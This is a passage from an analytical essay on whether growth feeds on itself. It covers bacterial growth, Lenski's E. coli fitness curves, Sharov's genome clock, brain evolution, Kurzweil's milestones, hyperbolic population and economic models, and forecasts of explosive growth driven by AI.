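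The older one-in-three figure was about how abruptly takeoff would happen, and the new one is about how soon superintelligence will arrive. But the new forecast puts his 2018 prediction at risk. If superintelligence arrived within a year and world output doubled in the year after that, there would be no time for a complete four-year doubling first. The prediction could still hold if output responded slowly to superintelligence.

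His argument about slightly worse versions could be right even if that prediction failed. He now fears that AI will take over more and more of AI research, rapidly increasing the amount and quality of work that goes into the next systems. Such progress has visible precursors, including the AI that already helps with research, but they may give very little warning.

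## Growth in living systems

AI that improves AI would be a process that speeds up its own growth, and living things have depended on such processes for billions of years. When a bacterium divides, both new cells can divide in turn, so the colony grows faster as it gets larger, as long as it has food. Biologists have measured this kind of growth in cultures over a few hours and in laboratory evolution over decades. Some have also tried to measure it over the whole history of life, with much poorer data.

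### A bacterial culture

In rich food at body temperature, the gut bacterium *E. coli* can divide about every 20 minutes. One cell weighs roughly 10⁻¹⁵ kilograms and the Earth weighs 6 × 10²⁴, so the descendants of a single cell would outweigh the Earth once there were more than 6 × 10³⁹ of them. The number of doublings required is:

*n* = log(6 × 10³⁹) / log 2 = 132.1

The 133rd doubling would come after 44 hours and 20 minutes. The colony would weigh about 4,700 tonnes at the end of the first day, as much as a small ship, and as much as 3,700 Earths at the end of the second. The starting figures hardly matter. If each cell weighed a tenth as much, the colony would reach the same weight only about an hour later.

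Real cultures stop growing long before this. *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* (Fink and Manhart, 2026) uses a simple model with three phases. In the lag phase, cells adjust to fresh food and do not yet divide. In the exponential phase, they divide at a constant rate. In the stationary phase, they have run out of food and their number stops rising. Growth follows a rough S-curve that bends more sharply than a logistic curve, so it may be impossible to tell from the growth rate that the exponential phase is about to end.

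As in the 1942 Chicago reactor, feedback in the culture produces only exponential growth, because having more cells doesn't make each one divide faster. The percentage growth rate can rise only if the cells become better at dividing, which they do over enough generations.

### Sixty thousand generations of *E. coli*

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started 12 populations of *E. coli* from the same ancestor. Every day, researchers move 1% of each culture into fresh liquid containing a little glucose. The cells multiply a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 generations, and then stop growing until the next transfer. Every 500 generations the researchers freeze a sample. The bacteria survive freezing, so they can later compete against their descendants.

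Fitness in this experiment is the growth rate of the evolved bacteria divided by that of a reference strain, usually the ancestor, when the two compete in the same flask. A fitness of 1.2 means that the evolved bacteria go through 20% more doublings in the same time. Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski (2013), in *Long-Term Dynamics of Adaptation in Asexual Populations*, followed fitness over 50,000 generations and found that it kept rising, but ever more slowly. They compared two curves that behave this way. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, give the best fits:

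Power law: *w* = (1 + 0.00515 × *t*)^0.095

Hyperbolic: *w* = 1 + 0.7007 × *t* / (*t* + 4,431)

Here *w* is average fitness and *t* is time in generations. The second formula traces the part of a hyperbola that flattens towards a ceiling, at a fitness of about 1.70. The word "hyperbolic" is misleading here because hyperbolic growth steepens towards infinity. The table shows what each formula gives.

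| Generation | Power law | Hyperbolic formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 500 | 1.13 | 1.07 |
| 5,000 | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| 20,000 | 1.55 | 1.57 |
| 50,000 | 1.70 | 1.64 |
| 1 million | 2.25 | 1.70 |
| 1 billion | 4.34 | 1.70 |

The power law has no upper limit, but it grows extremely slowly. Fitness would reach 2 after about 286,000 generations, or nearly 120 years of daily transfers. Doubling again, to 4, would take almost 1,500 times as long.

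Wiser and his co-authors also fitted both curves to shorter stretches of data, such as the first 20,000 generations, and used them to predict the rest. The curve with the ceiling always underestimated later improvement, as S-curve forecasts often do. The power law predicted it accurately.

Lenski and colleagues then tested both curves on new data. They ran more than 1,100 competitions with nine of the populations, using samples from generations 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000. Over those 20,000 generations, average fitness rose by 5.1%. The power law had predicted a rise of 3.9%, and the formula with a ceiling had predicted 1.3%. Fitness rose slightly more in the second half of the period than in the first, so these samples alone give no evidence of the slowdown that is obvious over the whole experiment. Lenski and his co-authors think the slowdown didn't show up because the gains had become too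 small and they had tested too few populations.

To explain why improvement slows down, Wiser and his co-authors derived a power law from two effects. A helpful mutation tends to add less to bacteria that are already fit, and bacteria with different helpful mutations compete, so some of those mutations are lost. However, *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) found that the slowdown alone is little help in choosing between explanations. Even models in which mutations don't directly alter each other's effects are hard to rule out using only the fitness curve.

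Several populations evolved much higher mutation rates early in the experiment. This is the closest the bacteria came to self-improvement, because evolution had sped up its own supply of new variants. These populations gained fitness faster, as the model of Wiser and colleagues had predicted. But between generations 40,000 and 60,000, the three that Lenski and colleagues tested gained only 5% to 8%, compared with 2.5% to 6% for the other six they tested. Diminishing returns explain why a higher mutation rate would help so little. If ten times as many mutations had the same effect as ten times as many generations, the power law implies that fitness would end up only about a quarter higher.

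One population evolved the ability to eat citrate, a chemical in the liquid that neither the ancestor nor the other 11 populations could use as food. Lenski and colleagues left this population out of their tests because the standard method no longer worked on it, so their curve describes only bacteria that got better at living on the same food.

Fink and Manhart reanalysed the competitions using fitness per daily cycle instead of fitness per generation and found the same long-term trend, although the two measures ranked the 12 populations differently at almost every date. It is less clear whether other organisms follow a power law. *Power law fitness landscapes and their ability to predict fitness* compared several models on yeast strains that had evolved for about 500 generations. The power law was the most probable, but the data did not reject any of the other models.

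### Sharov's genome clock

Bacteria in a flask face the same conditions every day, which may be why their progress slows. Over the history of life, however, organisms have moved into new environments and evolved new body plans. *Genome increase as a clock for the origin and evolution of life* (Sharov, 2006) proposes that complexity has grown exponentially over that history, much as the number of transistors on a chip has.

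Total DNA is a poor measure of complexity, since some single-celled organisms have far more of it than people do. The geneticist Alexei Sharov instead used the "functional non-redundant genome", which includes only DNA that has some function and counts repeated material once. He estimated it for five groups. The last column of the table follows from his figures, assuming eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus) appeared 2.05 billion years ago, the middle of his range.

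| Group | First appeared (billion years ago) | Functional genome (million base pairs) | Doubling time since the previous group (million years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prokaryotes, such as bacteria | 3.5 | 0.5 | |
| Eukaryotes | 1.8 to 2.3 | 2.9 | 570 |
| Worms | 1.0 | 73 | 230 |
| Fish | 0.5 | 133 | 570 |
| Mammals | 0.125 | 480 | 200 |

Sharov fitted a straight line to the logarithms:

log₁₀(genome size) = 8.64 + 0.89 × time

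Time is in billions of years and is negative in the past. A slope of 0.89 means the functional genome grew 7.8-fold every billion years, or doubled about every 340 million years. When Sharov varied the two oldest and least certain points, the growth factor ranged from 4.6 to 15.3, or a doubling time of 250 to 450 million years.

He suggests three feedbacks that could produce exponential growth. Some genes help others survive, such as a gene that makes DNA copying more accurate. New genes usually start as copies of old ones, so a larger genome has more raw material. Larger genomes also build more kinds of tissue and chemical pathways in which new genes can be useful. These feedbacks make it plausible that larger genomes grow faster, but exponential growth requires their growth rate to be strictly proportional to their size. Slightly weaker feedbacks would make growth slower than exponential,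 and slightly stronger ones would make it faster.

Five points are too few to show which of these happened, even though Sharov's line fits them with an R² of 0.97. A curve with one more parameter would have to remove 98% of the squared error left by the straight line to get a better AICc score. The doubling times in the table differ by almost a factor of three and show no steady rise or fall.

The choice of groups also affects the slope. For the two oldest groups, Sharov used the smallest genomes known among living members, which belong to parasites that may have lost genes. Among more recent groups, he looked for those whose genomes had grown most. He left out plants partly because their functional genomes had not grown as fast as those of vertebrates. He argued that only lineages that overcame the limits on genome size can reveal the trend. But starting with the smallest genomes and ending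 with those that grew most makes growth look faster than it was for most of life.

### Life older than the Earth?

Extending Sharov's line backwards gives a single base pair, the smallest possible genome, about 9.7 billion years ago. The Earth is only 4.5 billion years old. Sharov and Gordon (2013), in *Life Before Earth*, conclude that life began elsewhere and reached the Earth from space. They give a margin of 2.5 billion years either way, which still leaves life older than the planet. They also mention that another measure of complexity puts its origin 5 to 6 billion years ago. (Their stated doubling time of 376 million years doesn't match the slope of the 2006 line, although their date for the origin of life does.)

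The journal printed three reviewers' objections alongside Sharov's original paper. Eugene Koonin pointed out that prokaryotes were the only life on Earth for the first 1.5 to 2 billion years, but the chart has only one point for them. There is no evidence that their largest genomes grew during that time. He thinks it more likely that genomes grew quickly at first, stopped growing for a long time, and then grew quickly again when eukaryotes appeared.

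Chris Adami, whose definition of complexity Sharov had used, called the paper "an example of how not to analyze data". He wrote that his own marathon times also fell along a straight line, but he would not use them to predict when he would run faster than sound. He thought it more reasonable to expect a series of exponentials, with the rate changing when life reorganised itself, for example when single-celled life became multicellular. He also found it inconceivable that life began with only a few units of DNA. If the first organisms already had a fairly large genome, the line should stop at that size. The third reviewer, Arcady Mushegian, agreed that early life seems to have had very little time to become so complex, but said it remained to be seen whether the growth was exponential.

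Sharov replies that the alternative requires unusually fast early growth. Growing from one base pair to 500,000 takes 19 doublings. If that happened within 500 million years on the young Earth, the genome doubled every 26 million years, about 13 times as fast as it did afterwards. He and Gordon expect early genomes to have grown more slowly than later ones, because the earliest organisms lacked the machinery that now copies genes reliably. They also argue that the sudden changes in the fossil record are mostly changes in body shape or in which species were common, and that genomes could have been growing steadily throughout.

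This is a fair challenge to theories of life's origin, but it gives little support to a 9.7-billion-year exponential. More than 60% of that period lies before the first data point. If extending a trend that far leads to such a surprising conclusion, the trend could be wrong. Koonin recommends assuming that life began on Earth about 4 billion years ago until there is direct evidence against it.

### Other measures of complexity

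Sharov's figures for the last 500 million years depend heavily on which DNA he counts as functional. About 5% of the mammal genome is conserved between species, and Sharov raised the functional share to 15% to allow for DNA that is functional in only some species. For fish he used the third of the pufferfish genome that contains genes, and Adami objected that this probably misses DNA that regulates those genes. If the 5% figure were used, mammals would have 160 million functional base pairs and fish 133 million, so nearly all of the growth between the two groups would disappear.

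Research on human genes also suggests that growth slowed around this time. In *Growth of Biological Complexity from Prokaryotes to Hominids* (2021), Vinogradov and Anatskaya dated human genes by how widely related genes occur in other organisms. A gene shared with bacteria is very old, while one found only in mammals is recent. They reasoned that complex bodies need complex control, so they checked whether the genes from each stage of evolution included an unusually large share of regulatory genes, which control other genes, cells or organs.

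Different kinds of regulatory genes expanded at different stages, but almost none did so after the appearance of the bony vertebrates, the group that includes most fish and all land vertebrates. Vinogradov and Anatskaya found that genes for the nervous system also fit this pattern when they excluded smell receptors, which vary more than a hundredfold in number among mammals. The one exception was a later burst of new genes for transcription factors, proteins that switch genes on and off, in mammals with a placenta. They doubt that this burst reflects greater complexity, because turtles have about 20 times as many genes of the main type involved as birds do.

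Their method measures the share of regulatory genes among new genes, so a lower share doesn't mean the total stopped growing. They also studied only the lineage that leads to humans. Even so, their result is hard to reconcile with one steady process from bacteria to mammals, and they conclude that the mechanisms behind growing complexity changed over time.

The number of genes is a poor guide to an organism's complexity. Vogel and Chothia (2006), in *Protein Family Expansions and Biological Complexity*, compared 38 species of eukaryotes, using the number of different cell types as a measure of complexity. Vertebrates have about 170 cell types and nematode worms 30 or fewer, but by the counts available at the time, people have 22,220 genes, a nematode 20,050 and a small flowering plant 26,750. Across all 38 species, the number of genes accounted for only 29% of the variation in cell types.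 Of 1,219 broad families of proteins, 194 had sizes that correlated strongly with the number of cell types, and half of those help to regulate cells or work outside them, for example in the immune system.

Biologists have no agreed measure of complexity, so it is hard to say whether it has increased in general. Veit, Gascoigne and Salguero-Gómez (2025), in *Evolution, Complexity, and Life History Theory*, write that biologists have very little evidence for or against such a trend, although most believe in it. They add that selection often favours simplicity, as when perennial plants evolve into annuals.

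### Fossil diversity and body size

Fossils provide far more data than Sharov's five points, but palaeontologists have fitted all three main growth curves to them. Jack Sepkoski, who compiled a standard record of marine animals, modelled their diversity with logistic curves, reasoning that new groups arise less often and old ones die out more often as the seas fill up. Michael Benton included life on land and argued in the 1990s that the number of families had grown exponentially, because organisms kept moving into new habitats and there was no sign of a fixed ceiling. In 2007 Alexander Markov and Andrey Korotayev found that a hyperbola fitted the number of marine genera better than a logistic or exponential curve. They proposed a feedback in which diverse communities are more stable, so genera survive longer and diversity rises faster.

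They disagree partly because they counted different things. A family contains one or more genera, and an order contains one or more families. Early in a group's history, a new genus is often different enough to count as a new family too. Later, most new genera belong to existing families, so the number of families can level off while the number of genera keeps growing. The number of orders levels off even sooner. Growth may also differ between land and sea, since plants and animals colonised the land much later and had more room to spread.

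The fossil record makes recent growth in the number of genera look faster than it was, which makes it harder to tell a hyperbola from an exponential. Young rocks are more common and easier to study than old ones. A living genus also counts as present from its earliest known fossil until today, even if nobody has found any fossils from the time between, while an extinct genus drops out of the count after its last known fossil.

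The maximum size of living things has grown in steps. Jonathan Payne and colleagues reported in 2009 that it had increased by about 16 orders of magnitude over 3.5 billion years, with roughly three quarters of the increase coming in two short episodes. The first, around 1.9 billion years ago, followed the appearance of eukaryotic cells, and the second, between about 600 and 450 million years ago, followed the rise of large many-celled organisms. Both came after increases in atmospheric oxygen. On average, maximum size doubled every 66 million years, but that rate fits almost none of the actual history. Life seems to have got past old limits by changing how it worked, as the citrate-eating bacteria did.

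### From apes to people

Yudkowsky draws a much more direct lesson for AI from evolution. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he uses the growth of the hominid brain to argue that added intelligence brings high returns. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Large brains are costly. They use a lot of energy and make birth more dangerous.
2. Natural selection therefore enlarges a brain only if the extra ability more than pays for itself.
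3. Hominid brains kept growing for millions of years, so extra ability must have kept paying.
4. This did not take exponentially more evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*.
5. The practical gains were enormous. People have about three times as many neurons as chimpanzees, and only people have built cities and spacecraft.
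6. Modest improvements to an AI's size or design could therefore also bring enormous gains.

The fourth step fits the rough dates. *Australopithecus* lived about 4 million years ago, *Homo erectus* appeared about 2 million years ago and *Homo sapiens* about 300,000 years ago, so the two intervals were similar in length. This is evidence against an extreme "intelligence fizzle".

The third step shows less than it may seem to, because selection continues as long as the next improvement's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, even if each improvement helps less than the one before. Lenski's bacteria were still improving after 60,000 generations, although their gains had shrunk steeply. Brains could also have grown because they became easier to feed, for example once hominids ate more meat or learned to cook.

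Neuron counts are also only a rough guide to ability. An African elephant has about 250 billion neurons, nearly three times as many as a person, though most of them are in the cerebellum, which helps control movement. This makes it hard to estimate how much any single factor adds to ability, but it is consistent with Yudkowsky's view that better design matters as well as size.

A common reply is that culture explains most of the gap between chimpanzees and people. People had brains of about the modern size for hundreds of thousands of years before anyone farmed, and their brains didn't have to grow again for them to invent writing or steam engines. What changed was the amount of knowledge each generation inherited. On this view, the gap mostly reflects the number of minds that have contributed to our knowledge, rather than the power of each mind.

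But culture can also produce an abrupt change. Suppose each generation makes 10 discoveries and passes on 90% of what it knows. Knowledge levels off at 100 discoveries, when each generation loses as many as it makes. If better learners passed on 99%, the limit would be 1,000. A 10% improvement in learning would raise the limit tenfold, although people would need many generations to approach it. So even if culture explains most of what people have achieved, a small change in the brain could have made that culture possible.

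Whether AI could make a similar leap is unclear. AI systems learn from a vast amount of human writing, so they have had much of the benefit of culture from the start. But developers can copy everything one system has learned into another, which people can't do with their children.

In a different reply, Christiano argues that evolution selected apes for survival and reproduction, and that for most of their history a talent for technology helped little with either. Evolution may therefore have left easy improvements to that talent unmade. When conditions changed and the talent became useful, evolution could make those improvements quickly, and the result looked like a sudden leap. AI developers have been trying to make their systems useful all along, so Christiano expects them to have fewer easy improvements left to find.

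This weakens the analogy considerably, but only if developers have been aiming at the right abilities. They can only train and test for what they know how to measure. If research ability depends on some skill that their tests miss, they could have neglected that skill, much as evolution did not select for technological ability.

Human evolution is also the only case we can learn from. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom have pointed out that anyone able to ask how hard it was for intelligence to evolve must live somewhere it did. Even if the equivalent of apes on nearly every planet never evolved human-level intelligence, the people asking would be descended from the exceptions.

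## Claims of accelerating growth across human and natural history

Sharov put five groups of organisms on one curve. Ray Kurzweil has tried to put all of history on one curve, from the first cells to the computer, and argues that the pace of change has risen throughout. Other researchers have looked for acceleration in a narrower record, the growth of world population and economic output.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

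Kurzweil proposed his "law of accelerating returns" in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and expanded on it in a 2001 essay. He argues that the pace of change in evolutionary systems, living and technological, tends to increase exponentially because each stage supplies tools for the next. Brains can learn faster than genes can change, for example, and people now use computers to design better computers. When one method nears its limits, he expects inventors to find another. He predicts a "Singularity" around 2045, when machine intelligence will transform human life.

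Kurzweil estimates that the rate of progress doubles every ten years, and calculates that the 21st century will therefore bring about 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. Counting each decade at its final rate gives 20, 40, 80 and so on up to 10,240 years, or 20,460 in total. If the rate rises smoothly instead, the total is about 14,800. Both calculations describe ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil also makes the stronger claim that the percentage growth rate is itself rising exponentially.

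Much of Kurzweil's evidence comes from computing. The researcher Ilkka Tuomi challenged this evidence in 2002 and 2003, arguing that the common versions of Moore's law did not fit the historical data on chips and that Kurzweil had extended them far beyond what the data supported. Kurzweil replied that growth is still exponential even if the exact doubling time is disputed. This is a good defence of exponential progress in chips but a weak one of accelerating returns, because whether growth is accelerating depends on whether the disputed doubling times are shrinking.

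### Milestones that form a straight line

Kurzweil's broadest evidence is a chart of milestones, including the origin of life, the first mammals, stone tools, writing and the computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each milestone occurred, and the vertical axis shows how long the next one took to arrive. Both axes are logarithmic. The points lie close to a straight line that falls towards the present, which seems to show that change has sped up steadily.

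But the way people choose milestones can produce this line. Suppose someone picks events at regular steps on a logarithmic timeline:

| Milestone (years ago) | Years until the next milestone |
|---|---|
| 1 billion | 900 million |
| 100 million | 90 million |
| 10 million | 9 million |
| 1 million | 900,000 |
| 100,000 | 90,000 |

Every gap is 0.9 times the milestone's age, so:

log(gap) = log(age) + log 0.9

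This is a perfectly straight line, whatever happened on those dates.

A list of milestones can appear to accelerate even if history did not, and even if nobody deliberately chose dates to produce that pattern. Suppose equally important events have always occurred at a constant rate, and the chance that a historian lists one is inversely proportional to its age. Ten times as many events occurred between 1 billion and 100 million years ago as between 100 million and 10 million years ago, but the historian is on average only a tenth as likely to list each one. Both periods therefore supply the same number of milestones, even though the later one is a tenth as long.

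The line also points to a singularity at whatever date the chart-maker treats as the present. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, showed this in 2006 by redrawing Kurzweil's chart with earlier end dates. If each gap between milestones is a fixed share of the time remaining, infinitely many milestones fit before the end date, so someone who drew the chart in 1900 would have found a singularity in 1900.

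To answer the charge that he had picked convenient events, Kurzweil plotted 15 lists of key events compiled by other people and organisations, including Carl Sagan and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. They formed much the same line, so his own preferences are unlikely to have produced the pattern. However, the compilers all knew far more about the recent past than the distant past, so their lists share a bias towards recent events.

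Many of those lists came from the physicist Theodore Modis, who had used them in 2002 to reach a different conclusion. Modis combined them into 28 milestones and assumed that all were equally important. He defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it added multiplied by the time until the next milestone. A milestone followed by a 1,000-year gap therefore added ten times as much complexity as one followed by a 10,000-year gap. He fitted an exponential and a logistic curve to the results and preferred the logistic one, which implied that the pace of change had already peaked and that future milestones would come further apart.

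Modis's conclusion is no more reliable than Kurzweil's, because it depends on the same gaps between events and so has the same bias. S-curves fitted to unfinished growth also tend to put the inflection point near the present. History may well have accelerated, since stone hand axes changed little for more than a million years. But measuring the acceleration requires a quantity that doesn't depend on which events later writers remember.

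### Infinite population in November 2026

In a 1960 article in *Science*, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a hyperbola to about 2,000 years of world population estimates. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026.

David Roodman, an economist who studied long-run growth for Open Philanthropy, explains their reasoning in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020). Exponential growth doesn't require people to affect one another. If two separate populations each grow by 1% a year, so does their total. But people do affect one another. They compete for food and land, which slows growth, and they copy one another's inventions, which speeds it up. If copying matters more, a larger population will have a higher percentage growth rate. The fitted formula was:

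population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The next table compares it with United Nations estimates.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

For the first 15 years the forecast was too low. But the growth rate peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s and then fell, whereas the formula had it rising to 14% by 2020. When the predicted date arrived, world population was about 8.3 billion and growing by less than 1% a year. According to Roodman, the average number of births per woman had fallen from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s.

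World output followed a similar path. Scott Alexander's blog post *1960* (2019) plots how long the world economy took to double at different dates. For most of history the doubling times fell along a nearly straight line that would have reached zero in the early 21st century.

### More people, more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer offered an explanation for this long acceleration in 1993. In its simplest form, his model has three steps:

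1. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, and everyone can use the invention. Technology, *A*, therefore grows at a percentage rate proportional to the population, *P*.
2. Better technology produces more food from the same land. Extra people also produce more, but each adds less than the last because they share the land.
3. Whenever people have more than they need to survive, the population grows until the surplus has gone.

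In symbols:

growth rate of *A* = *g* × *P*

output = *A* × *P*^α

growth rate of *P* = *g* × *P* / (1 − *α*)

Here *g* measures how inventive people are, and *α*, which is less than 1, measures how much extra workers add to output. The last line follows because output per person stays at subsistence level. If *α* is 0.5, doubling the technology lets the same land support four times as many people. With the same *α*, if 10 million people improve technology by 0.01% a year, the population grows by 0.02% a year. Once there are 100 million people, technology improves by 0.1% a year and the population grows by 0.2%. Population growth is hyperbolic because its rate rises in proportion to the population.

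Kremer tested the model on population estimates going back a million years. According to Roodman, Kremer's data up to 1960 imply that doubling the population multiplied its growth rate by about 2.3, slightly more than the model predicts.

Kremer also compared five regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. The more people a region had in 10,000 BC, the more advanced its technology was in 1500. The two rankings would match exactly by chance only once in 120 times. But larger regions also had more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, so population may not be the cause.

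### A smooth curve or a few jumps

In 2000, Robin Hanson proposed an alternative that modelled world output over two million years as the sum of several exponentials, each with its own doubling time. The economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting, 900 years under farming and 15 years under industry.

Early industry, like a small but fast-growing AI sector, could grow for a long time without noticeably affecting total output. At these doubling times, its share of output then rises from 10% to 90% in less than a century, so the economy's growth rate seems to jump even though neither farming nor industry is growing faster than before.

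By these figures, output doubled nearly 280 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and 60 times as fast under industry as under farming. Another jump of similar size would make the economy double every three weeks to three months. Hanson's 2000 paper suggested a doubling time of days or weeks. Two jumps are weak evidence about how large a third would be or whether there will be one.

Roodman instead developed a hyperbolic model with random shocks. An epidemic might delay an invention, for example, which would slow later growth. Using output estimates back to 10,000 BC, he found that a tenfold increase in world output multiplied its growth rate by about 3.5. The model's median forecast is that output becomes infinite in 2047, with about a 1 in 10⁶⁹ chance that it never does. That probability assumes the model is exactly right, which Roodman doesn't believe. He takes the result as a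 sign that growth could speed up enormously or the world economy could collapse.

Recent growth has been slower than the model predicts. Davidson (2021), in a report for Open Philanthropy, notes that models of this kind imply growth of about 7% a year by now, roughly twice the actual rate. Adjusting for this delayed the predicted explosion by about 40 years. According to an objection quoted in the post *Hyperbolic growth*, world output grew by about 6% in 1965 and has since doubled three times, but now grows by only about 3.5% a year. A slowdown over so many doublings seems to have no precedent, so the fastest growth may already be behind us.

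The early data are also very poor. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020), Ben Garfinkel found almost no evidence that growth had been accelerating steadily before the Industrial Revolution. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all came from one speculative paragraph in an older book. Garfinkel thinks that a single rise in the growth rate over the centuries around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as a hyperbola.

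Raising a single population estimate by half can make the early acceleration disappear. Kremer's series gives populations of 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500. The average doubling time fell from about 1,850 years before AD 1 to about 1,140 years between AD 1 and 1500. But if the population in AD 1 was 255 million, the doubling time rose from about 1,670 years to about 2,040.

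Paul Christiano, replying to Garfinkel, accepted that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 were probably too noisy to use, but he still preferred continuous acceleration. Growth clearly sped up after 1500, when the data are better, and he thought three exponentials fitted this period terribly, despite having more parameters than a hyperbola. He added that people believe in sudden agricultural and industrial revolutions partly because of the kind of guesswork that Garfinkel rejects.

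In his comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, Roodman points out that Garfinkel mostly tests whether the growth rate rose in proportion to output, but output would still reach infinity if the rate rose more slowly than that. Roodman concedes that his own model, when fitted to data up to 1700, gave only about a 10% chance of output as high as the 1820 figure. He thinks that growth may have accelerated in episodes, and that these may all be over. But if the episodes have been getting larger and closer together, a series of them could also lead to a singularity.

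In *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, calls the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with acceleration. This seems fair for the whole period, but we can hardly tell a hyperbola from a few jumps in the data before 1500. The feedback between people and ideas is more useful for forecasting than the shape of the curve, because we can ask whether that feedback still operates.

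### Why the feedback stopped

Davidson argues that the acceleration stopped in the late 19th century. Until then, higher output allowed more people to survive, and more people produced more ideas. From about 1880, people in the richest countries had fewer children as they grew richer, so extra output raised incomes instead of population. One explanation, which Roodman takes from the economist Oded Galor, is that new technology increased the demand for skills, so parents had fewer children and spent more on educating each one.

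If the loop caused the acceleration, growth should have stopped accelerating soon afterwards. It did in the richest countries, where output per person has grown by about 2% a year since around 1900. Davidson concludes that the main cause of this change was probably not that ideas became harder to find, because several growth models imply that growth would have kept accelerating if population had continued to rise with output.

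Steady growth since then also needs explaining, because in most models that try to explain technological progress, growth remains exponential only if some parameter has exactly the right value. Growth accelerates if the value is slightly higher and fades if it is slightly lower. Davidson thinks it about 75% likely that steady growth came from an exponentially growing number of researchers, whose extra effort made up for the rising difficulty of research. Bloom et al. found the same combination of growing effort and rising difficulty in computer chip research.

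On this view, the steady 2% growth need not continue. The number of researchers can't keep growing much faster than the population forever, and the United Nations expects population growth to slow sharply this century. Davidson therefore thinks that without a major advance in AI, economic growth is more likely to slow than to remain exponential.

### Workers that an economy can build

An economy can use spare output to build more machines but not more people, which limits what the extra machines can achieve. In Davidson's example, handing out more and more laptops makes people more productive at first, but eventually there is nobody left to use the extra ones.

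AI that could do the work of people would remove this limit. A company could spend its profits on more AI workers, which would produce more goods and ideas and so pay for still more AI workers. Davidson argues that this would restore the old loop between population and ideas, with AI systems in place of people. He asks whether it could cause "explosive growth", which he defines as world output growing by more than 30% a year. At 30%, output doubles every 2.6 years.

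Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argue in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* that growth driven by reinvestment accelerates only if doubling both machines and research spending more than doubles output. The estimates they take from Bloom and his colleagues imply that doubling research spending eventually improves technology by about 25%. If machines earn 30% of income and the number of workers is fixed, doubling the machines raises output by about 23%. Together, the two changes raise output by 54%, which isn't enough to pay for another doubling of both, so growth slows down.

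Suppose the economy can also double its workers by building AI. Twice as many workers with twice as many machines can make twice as much, and with technology 25% better, output rises by a factor of 2.5. This is more than enough to pay for the next doubling, so growth accelerates even though research is becoming harder. Growth would still accelerate even if shortages of land or other resources meant that doubling workers and machines raised output by only 61%.

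Erdil and Besiroglu add that growth could reach 30% a year even without better technology, if AI workers were cheap enough. Using an estimate that matching a human brain requires 10¹⁵ calculations a second, they calculated that an AI worker would cost about $15,000 at 2023 hardware prices. An economy could then grow by 30% a year by investing about 20% of its output, a share that many countries already invest. But if matching a brain takes ten times as much computing, an AI worker would cost $150,000, and the economy would have to invest everything it produced to grow that fast. Nobody knows which estimate is closer, though hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years, and at that rate they would fall tenfold in a little over eight years.

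Growth could also exceed 30% a year for a while if AI took over most tasks quickly. In one of Erdil and Besiroglu's more pessimistic cases, AI can do 90% of tasks almost without limit, but people must do the rest, and more output from one task is a poor substitute for output from another. Output rises about 32-fold as people move into the remaining tasks, which averages 41% a year if it takes ten years. If AI can do only 75% of tasks, output rises eightfold, or 23% a year over ten years. That increase would have to happen in less than eight years to average more than 30% a year.

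### What could prevent explosive growth

World growth took roughly 6,000 years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, and then more than 150 years to reach 3%. Davidson uses this history to answer the many people who find growth of 30% a year implausible because no country has sustained anything close to it. The same reasoning, Davidson argues, would have wrongly ruled out the earlier increases. Garfinkel's doubts about early data weaken the evidence for the first increase, but modern growth was certainly faster than any seen before.

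Davidson finds some other objections more convincing. A single essential task that still needs people could hold back growth, however productive AI becomes at other tasks. The task might be technically difficult, or people might want a human to do it, as with care for the elderly. He also notes the lack of early signs of a growth explosion. The economist William Nordhaus devised seven tests for whether one is approaching, using US data on productivity, wages and capital. Five showed no movement towards an explosion, and two showed movement so slow that it would not arrive until about 2100. But the data ended in 2014, too early to show the effects of recent AI.

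Erdil and Besiroglu estimate how likely each of nine objections is to prevent explosive growth:

| Objection | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | 10–33% |
| Land, energy or other inputs run short | 10–33% |
| Automation spreads slowly | 10–33% |
| AI is too unreliable or unsafe to use widely | 10–33% |
| Official statistics miss the growth | 10–33% |
| Research is harder than expected | 1–10% |
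| People prefer goods and services from other people | 1–10% |
| Past technologies did not speed up growth | 1–10% |
| Physics sets a limit | 1–10% |

On regulation, Erdil and Besiroglu point to Britain, which banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers evaded the bans, and Britain had repealed them by the 1840s. This shows how hard it is to keep a valuable technology from spreading, but it is weaker evidence about AI, because Britain was trying to keep its machines from other countries, not to limit their use at home. Training the largest AI models also takes enormous amounts of computing power, which is easier to monitor than smuggled blueprints. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that governments could restrict such training for some time, but expect this to become harder as the cost of training falls.

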